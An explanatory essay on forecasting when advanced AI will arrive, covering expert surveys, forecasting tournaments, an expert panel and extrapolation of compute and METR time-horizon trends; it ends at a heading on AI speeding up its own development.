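In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches, which means training similar models with more computing power and data, was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

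People who doubt short timelines often cite this figure, and it is fair evidence that most of the field did not expect bigger models to be enough for AGI. But it is hard to test as a forecast, because it sets no deadline by which it could be proved wrong and "current approaches" has no fixed meaning. Since early 2025, developers have trained models much more heavily through trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and have let them reason for longer before answering. If such a model became AGI, some respondents would call it a scaled-up version of what existed in 2025 and others would call it something new.

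The answer also fits a wide range of timelines. Someone could believe that scaling alone will fail and still expect researchers to find the missing ideas by 2030, perhaps with AI's help. The mathematical results don't prove the 76% wrong, since a model that proves theorems isn't AGI. But those results came from large neural networks of the same general kind, which suggests that such networks could improve further than many researchers believed.

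### From the milestones to HLMI

No single correction to the HLMI date fits both the mathematics and laundry forecasts, because the errors depend on the type of work. The open mathematics problem took about one-fifteenth of the time that respondents expected. Applying that ratio to the 24-year wait for HLMI in the 2023 survey would have put HLMI in 2025, but it had not arrived by the end of that year. The laundry forecast would push the date later.

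The order of the forecasts is more informative. In 2023, researchers dated HLMI to 2047 and the solution of a famous mathematics problem to 2050. These dates were compatible, because human mathematicians had not solved those problems either. But respondents thought a machine would probably outdo people at every ordinary job before it could solve such a problem. In fact, AI solved one while it was still unable to do many ordinary jobs. When asked which jobs would be among the last to be automated, participants also named ones in computing and mathematics most often, with 91 answers, compared with 56 for healthcare and 49 for management.

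The mistake weakens arguments on both sides. Sceptics who rely on the 2047 date are trusting people who misjudged which work is hard for machines, and forecasting HLMI depends on that judgement because HLMI arrives only when machines can do the hardest remaining task. People who take the Riemann proof as a sign that HLMI is close are also relying on the faulty order, which puts famous theorems at the end.

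Better milestone forecasts might not have resolved the disagreement over when HLMI will arrive. Epoch AI analysed forecasters' predictions for 2025 and found that those who expected HLMI after 2030 did only slightly better than those who expected it sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. Forecasters can instead disagree about what benchmark scores mean for HLMI, as do Lifland, who has argued for near dates, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away.

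The direction of the revisions is some evidence about timelines. Sarma and colleagues point out that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates, and they think this agreement strengthens the evidence. It does, but by less than the number of methods suggests, because forecasters saw the same impressive products at about the same time and read one another's work.

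The AI Impacts surveys also draw a new sample each time, so they cannot show whether respondents who were wrong about mathematics have since revised their other forecasts. That would require surveying the same people again, as in the repeated expert panels.

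## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Organizers of forecasting tournaments ask narrower questions than survey organizers do and publish scores once the answers are known. Survey organizers seldom check which respondents were right. In an expert panel, the same specialists answer new questions every month as the outcomes of their earlier forecasts become known. Both formats have produced track records for large groups of AI forecasters, but only over a few years.

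### How a tournament works

The format comes mainly from a competition on world affairs that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Competitors gave probabilities for events, and the organizers tracked their accuracy. Most of today's superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one of those years, and researchers found that they stayed accurate in later years.

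A tournament question needs rules for settling it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) points out that without such rules, two forecasters with opposite views can each claim to have been right. Tournament organizers usually tie rewards to accuracy, measured by a scoring rule such as the Brier score, whereas AI Impacts paid its survey respondents the same whatever they answered. In many tournaments, competitors also read and dispute one another's reasons.

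Pooling forecasts also helps. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), superforecasters' combined forecasts had an error score about a quarter lower than ordinary competitors' forecasts did. The paper warns that tidy tournament questions leave out much of the messiness of real decisions.

Forecasting crowds do well on most subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, in which events happened about as often as the crowds had predicted. The researchers also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Most groups that have tried to forecast AI progress have made biased forecasts.

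### Steinhardt's contest

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional superforecasters to predict AI scores on benchmarks that included MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The actual scores on MATH were in what Steinhardt called "the far right tail" of the forecasts, meaning the forecasters had given almost no probability to results that good. Steinhardt ran a follow-up contest for 2023, and the forecasts were too low again.

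Sarma and colleagues found that Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, and that the superforecasters' were furthest off. By the second year machine learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. Both accounts could be right, because Steinhardt followed the field closely and the typical researcher may have done much worse.

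### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, including 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other global threats. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counted 89 superforecasters when it announced the accuracy scores, and that count is more likely to be right.

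*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organizers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for more debate, and everyone forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process. Nobody could score forecasts about 2100, so the institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting what the other participants would say.

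Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 1%, and few people were persuaded to change their minds. Some participants who commented on the announcement blamed this on the format, in which a dozen mostly anonymous teammates exchanged written notes and often waited a week for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who finished were unusually committed.

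By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group had given to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
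| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts were less wrong on all four questions, which is evidence that they understood AI progress better. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but only if the four outcomes were independent. The rapid improvement of large language models lies behind all four, so the evidence is closer to one surprise than to four.

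These forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, which suggests they were not simply cautious about new technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

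In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts better for AI and worse for hydrogen and carbon capture. So forecasters can't assume that specialists generally exaggerate or that outsiders generally underestimate. Progress may have been slower than forecast in hydrogen and carbon capture because they depend on building expensive plants, and faster than forecast in AI because a company can improve a benchmark score by training another model.

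Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individuals failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the recent trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The formulas' success is therefore weak evidence about whether extending a trend would have predicted the olympiad result.

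### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, tested people who expected much faster progress than the tournament's participants. At the start of 2025 it invited its readers to forecast that year's AI results, and 421 did, some with strong forecasting records. Most were early in their careers. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

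| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
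| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were close overall, but not as close as Epoch AI suggested when it called them "on the money (for the most part)". At the time, Epoch AI put the OSWorld result at 66.3%. It later corrected that figure to 72.6%, which means two of the five forecasts were too low by more than ten points. The FrontierMath forecast was also partly lucky. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement guessed far too low and those who answered after it guessed somewhat too high, so the errors largely cancelled.

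The revenue forecasts were the furthest off. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the three companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year when 2025 began. But even with the correct figure, many forecasts would have been too low, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple and it grew almost fivefold. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 86% of the ranges contained it for three of the five benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue, so respondents were overconfident about revenue as well as forecasting too low.

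The forecast for public concern was wrong in the other direction, perhaps because people who follow AI closely assume that others will soon worry about it too. Respondents put a 60% chance on OpenAI raising its risk rating for its models in cybersecurity, 65% in autonomy, and 30% in chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as saying 50% each time, though three questions are too few to prove much. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2025 that a separate panel of biosecurity experts had made a similar mistake. Most of them thought AI would not cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it had already done so early in 2025.

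### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, began in June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years. Its first surveys drew 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year for taking part, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

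People who accept such an invitation may differ from those who refuse. Of the experts who answered, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at the largest AI laboratories, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the main results hardly changed. The four professions gave similar forecasts, so most of the disagreement is between individuals within each profession.

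Even careful organizers can misread their own question. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. They had asked what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, out of three, as the best description of 2030. An expected share of votes is different from a probability: a pollster may expect a candidate to win 52% of the vote and put the chance of victory at 80%. After readers pointed out the error, the institute corrected the wording to describe the 23% as an expected share of votes.

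The questions about particular quantities are clearer, and several answers have already fallen behind events. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed them in October 2026:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Experts: 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% within weeks of the survey closing in December 2025 |
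| Time horizon at 80% success on software tasks | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work that people do with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were the only group he compared that mostly overestimated it. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

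The programming result is weaker than it looks. The 33% in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* comes from only 15 problems, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader commented on the post that earlier models had each solved just one, but three different ones in total, so the number solved by the field as a whole rose by two. FrontierMath, with several hundred problems, is the stronger case. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of at least 90% by the end of 2030.

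The timing of Todd's review also favours his conclusion, because in October 2026 no forecast for the end of that year could yet have proved too fast. His own forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. But timing can't explain misses as large as those on FrontierMath, where AI passed the forecast for 2030 four years early.

The panel did better than the AI Impacts survey on famous mathematics problems, though still badly. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts said less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. Assuming the same chance every year, 60% by 2040 implies a median date around 2037, compared with about 2054 in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, and a chance of only 7 or 8% by the end of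 2026. But AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, as Todd notes, and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, that November.

### The panel's dates for AGI

In a spring 2026 survey, which the institute published in June, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These medians use the institute's strict definition, under which AI must outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. They also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. On that assumption, the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without it, the median expert's chance by 2039 falls to about 20%.

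The panel gave higher odds to something close to transformative AI than to AGI. It rated technologies on a ten-point scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture or the industrial revolution. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. They may think that AI can transform the economy before it meets the strict definition of AGI. Part of the gap may also arise because a few very confident experts can raise an average, while the AGI figures are medians.

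Panelists expected AI to have a slightly greater impact in 2026 than they did in 2025. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the question about the scale of AI's impact in both years, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose almost twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters also now expect faster progress on time horizons than the experts do. Their underestimates of benchmark progress in 2022 are a poor reason to ignore their current forecasts, because people who were too pessimistic about AI then can change their views.

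### From short-range accuracy to long-range dates

Murphy and colleagues hope to find out which panelists forecast best over a year or two and then give more weight to their views on 2040. The strongest argument for this approach is that forecasting skill lasted from year to year in the IARPA tournament. But its questions covered events at most about two years away, and competitors get frequent feedback to learn from on questions that short. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters and helped to run the 2022 tournament, has long doubted that superforecasting works over longer periods.

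In the only direct test so far, the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on long-term risk. Accurate and inaccurate participants held much the same mix of views, so a reader cannot settle the long-range dispute by siding with the best scorers. Accurate forecasters may still be better at long-range questions, but none of those questions has resolved. The test was also weak because many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that nearly everyone expected not to happen, and these do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

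*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests another reason for caution. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Karger and colleagues think people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of being embarrassed by events. If so, accuracy on next year's benchmarks is a poor guide to accuracy on long-range forecasts, because people forecast more carefully when someone will soon check the answer. The first real evidence will come in 2030, when many more of the tournament's questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

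AI forecasters will not remove the difficulty. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that specialized AI systems now equal or beat the best people on standard forecasting questions. How well this skill carries over to other questions is still unknown, and questions about AGI are very unlike the standard ones.

Short-range results can expose a problem in a long-range forecast, even if they can't replace it. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected the time horizon at 80% success to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, an increase of about 2.3 times in eight months. The same group expected the next increase of about 2.4 times, to eight hours, to take until 2030. These two forecasts are consistent only if progress slows sharply at the start of 2027, and the actual time horizon had almost reached 3.4 hours before the survey closed.

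Experts may have had reasons to expect AI progress to slow, such as limits on computing power or longer tasks being harder to learn. But forecasters who expected a slowdown have been wrong repeatedly since 2021, so the panel's dates for AI abilities are probably too late. That is a reason to put AGI earlier than 2050, but not to choose any particular year. The panel's misses all concern things AI can already do or sell, while its AGI date depends on the last professions and tasks where AI still falls short, and no resolved question has measured those.

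## Extending a measured trend to a date

A forecaster who distrusts both single experts and panels can instead extrapolate a measured trend. This involves choosing a regularly measured quantity, fitting a curve to its past values, deciding which value would represent the target, and finding the date when the curve reaches it. The method has a respectable record over short periods, and the median of all the forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not beat it.

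For a quantity that doubles at a steady rate, the last step is a line of arithmetic:

date = start date + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ starting value)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left before the quantity reaches the threshold. If the doubling time turns out to be twice as long, the wait is twice as long. If the threshold should have been ten times higher, the date moves 3.3 doubling times later, however short the original wait was. A forecaster can check the trend every year, but can discover that the threshold was wrong only when the quantity reaches it and the predicted event does not happen.

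### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used the brain's computing power as his threshold. He estimated it from the retina, whose work engineers had partly learned to imitate. In a 1998 article he reasoned that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and that a robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the brain at about 100 trillion instructions a second.

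Moravec's earlier book, *Mind Children* (1988), had used a figure of 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030, with machines of roughly human ability arriving alongside them. The hardware came early. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer from 1,100 Apple desktops that ran at that speed and cost about $5 million. By 2010 the fastest supercomputers were more than 100 times as powerful, but no program that ran on them had anything like a person's general ability.

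The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar estimate in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He multiplied the brain's 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 20 quadrillion calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2019, and later forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test, by convincing human judges that it was a person, in 2029. This time the computing trend did not hold either, because Kurzweil expected the doubling time to keep shrinking and it did not. A $700 graphics card of 2020 performed about 30 trillion calculations a second, so $1,000 bought less than a four-hundredth of what he had expected.

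How well Kurzweil's other predictions did depends heavily on who graded them. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, who compiled the corrected figures on AI forecasts with Kaj Sotala, had volunteers grade them independently, and they found roughly half correct. The volunteers also graded Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019, rating more than half false and only about a quarter true or nearly true.

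Both men were right that hardware mattered, but computing power only made intelligent machines possible. Neither estimate of the brain included the time researchers would need to find a method that used the power well. Moravec addressed this by arguing that AI programs had been poor because researchers had run them for decades on computers about as powerful as an insect's nervous system, and that better programs would follow better machines. Better programs did follow, but years after the machines he thought would be enough.

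### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that improved on this method. She asked when someone could afford to train a transformative model, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when a computer could run a brain. To guess how much computation the training would take, she used several biological quantities, or anchors. The smallest was the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The largest was the computation of all nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹. Estimates based on the size of the brain and of the genome fell in between.

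Cotra gave each anchor a weight, then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, budgets would grow and training methods would become more efficient. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. The anchors left a wide range of possible dates because the smallest and largest differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. If the largest affordable training run grew tenfold every two years, it would reach the largest anchor 34 years after the smallest.

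Like Moravec, Cotra treated a biological quantity as a sufficient amount of computation, but stated the uncertainty. The computation used to train Google's PaLM model exceeded the raw childhood figure in 2022, and the model was not transformative. Cotra had allowed for this by giving that anchor a weight of only 5%.

The curve was also wrong, in the other direction. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Epoch AI later estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra moved the median from 2050 to 2040, partly by adopting a lower threshold, a model that could automate research, including AI research. That part of the change did not come from a measurement.

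### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely used trend today tracks what AI can do rather than the computing power behind it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives AI agents a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and pays skilled people to do the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR measures the length of most tasks by the average time taken by the people who succeeded. Each AI agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length, and the agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

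An agent's horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. It also does not mean that the agent succeeds half the time on every task of that length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives time horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and four minutes for GPT-4. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in late 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026.

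The doubling time has shortened. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought there were good arguments for even faster progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, the best model that month, had a horizon about a quarter to a third that long.

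Since then, forecasts have usually been too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above what the long-run trend implied. Seven weeks later, Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecasts for software were much too conservative. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a similar miss for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. A trend fitted to data up to April 2026 had put their horizon at 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes within months.

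### How far to trust the numbers

Measurements of long time horizons are much less certain than those of short ones. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the test tasks are that long and METR often has to estimate how long a person would take on them. The curve is also hard to fit when an agent solves nearly every task. Since May 2026, METR has warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also affect long horizons more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the measured horizons of recent models by up to 20% but barely changed those of older models.

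The tasks have drawn criticism too. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* counts only seven tasks of eight hours or more among the original 170. Most of the tasks that take between a minute and five hours come from one collection, and about a third of the tasks in that collection have published solutions that models may have seen in training.

METR's doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human task times than its horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, whereas a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. The long tasks would then be harder than their times suggest, and the true doubling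 time would differ from the estimate.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying the time horizon by the same factor always represents the same amount of progress. Across 228 tasks, difficulty for an AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models moved beyond the easier range around the end of 2024, so the fast doubling in 2025 is more impressive than it looks on the chart.

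### From 12 hours to a month

Suppose the threshold is a task that takes a person a month, or 167 working hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. The threshold is 13.9 times that, or 3.8 doublings away. Those doublings would take 15 months at the recent rate of about four months each, or 27 months at the older rate of seven. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points and for a year-long task of 2,000 hours.

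| Starting value | Threshold | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 | One month | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 5.3 hours (bottom of the interval) | One month | October 2027 | December 2028 |
| 66 hours (top of the interval) | One month | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, May 2026 | One month | April 2028 | September 2029 |
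| 12 hours, February 2026 | One year | July 2028 | May 2030 |

METR's original paper, in March 2025, projected that models would reach a month-long horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Most of the dates are now earlier because models have since improved faster than the long-run trend.

Two dates in the table have already passed, and nobody can say with confidence whether the best models met them, because the tasks used to test the models are too short. In November 2026 METR published a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the update's title that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly "and are getting harder to measure".

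### Why 2% to 4% can be a large step

Trends in benchmark scores need more care than trends in time horizons, because a score can't go below 0% or above 100%. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow partly because he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, and much larger than one from 10% to 12%.

A model that improves steadily gains few points at first, many in the middle and few near the top, because most benchmarks have a few easy questions, a few very hard ones and many in between. Its odds of success, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, may still grow at the same rate throughout. A rise from 2% to 4% about doubles the odds, from 1 right answer for every 49 wrong to 1 for every 24. A rise from 10% to 12% increases them by less than a quarter, and a rise from 10% to 20% slightly more than doubles them.

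The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 41% over 2025 and to 94% by September 2026. The monthly gain nearly doubled in the second period when measured in percentage points, but grew by only about a fifth when measured in the logarithm of the odds. A forecaster who had extended the log-odds trend in a straight line at the end of 2025 would have expected about 91% by September 2026, well above the expert panel's forecast for 2030.

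This calculation benefits from hindsight, and the starting score of 2% represented only a handful of solved problems, so one lucky answer would have changed the slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a score of 0% doesn't show whether a model is bad or terrible. Scores near 100% likewise make strong models hard to tell apart.

### Evidence of faster progress since 2024

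To get around these limits, Ho and colleagues combined many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their statistical method estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each AI together, so the AIs don't all need to take the same tests. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

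Epoch AI also looked for a speed-up in four separate measures and found it in three. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. This suggests that AI companies sped up progress on what they trained models to do, especially programming and mathematics. The time horizon and the index are also not independent evidence, since both rely on tasks that a computer can mark.

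In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, providing a measure of progress that doesn't use benchmarks. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text before it is trained further. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that better prediction underlies most of what AI systems can do. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

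Extending the steeper line would be risky. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation for the break, that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of accumulated improvements at about the same time. If so, the break is a one-off catch-up, and the line should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Less than a year of data isn't enough to distinguish a one-off catch-up from a lasting change in the trend.

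Loss is also only a rough measure of ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by practising tasks. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out these gains, but considers it an excellent research tool. The index and METR's combined measure show no break like the one in the loss. In December, METR researchers hypothesised that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

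*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes another sign of acceleration, METR's finding that abilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Still, METR saw that evidence and does not sell AI models. Together, these measures make a return to the pre-2024 pace look unlikely in the near term, but they support a range of faster rates.

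### Which horizon would amount to AGI

The main objection to dates drawn from the time horizon is that nobody knows which horizon, if any, amounts to AGI. METR does not claim to know. It writes on its time-horizon page that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, since the tasks are self-contained, mostly from software work and computer-checkable. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. In January, METR (2026) added that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth handing to AI, and that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can do.

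One reply is to set the threshold high and accept a later forecast date. If doubling stays steady, even a tenfold error in the threshold shifts the date by only 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower. On this view, the exact horizon hardly matters for judging whether AGI is five years away or thirty.

Another reply is that the horizon might start to grow faster than exponentially. A person who can manage a two-year project can usually manage a four-year one, so beyond some length, longer tasks may be no harder, and the horizon could become unlimited by a finite date. This is possible, but when METR compared the curves on models released up to March 2025, a steady exponential fitted much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Some forecasters avoid the problem by using uplift instead.

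The reply about a high threshold works only if real work differs from METR's tasks by a fixed factor. The technology writer Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the factor is not fixed. Naam uses the capabilities index to estimate that the best models had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. According to Naam, data on how the companies' own staff use AI imply a horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

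Part of this gap probably comes from the conversion. METR's last measured value at 80% was 3.1 hours in May, and reaching 26.7 hours in under four months would take three doublings, far faster than any measured trend. But 3.1 hours is about 15 times OpenAI's figure. If that ratio stayed constant, it would delay every date in the table by about four doublings, or 16 to 27 months. Naam also finds that the horizon in OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts implied. If that continues, the doubling time for real work is longer, and the dates could be many years later. Four months of data from one company are not enough to tell whether it will continue, and Naam's critics have suggested that some of the real tasks were impossible for anyone.

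*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are what Simon called ill-structured problems, which longer software tasks do not test. A date extrapolated from METR's time horizon therefore predicts only when models will be able to complete long software tasks.

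## AI 2027 and models in which AI speeds up its own development

Extending METR's trend in a straight line assumes that people will keep improving AI at their recent pace. If AI starts doing part of that work, progress should speed up, and the straight line will give dates that are too late. The April 2025 scenario *AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to calculate this effect and put a date on the result.

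### The feedback argument

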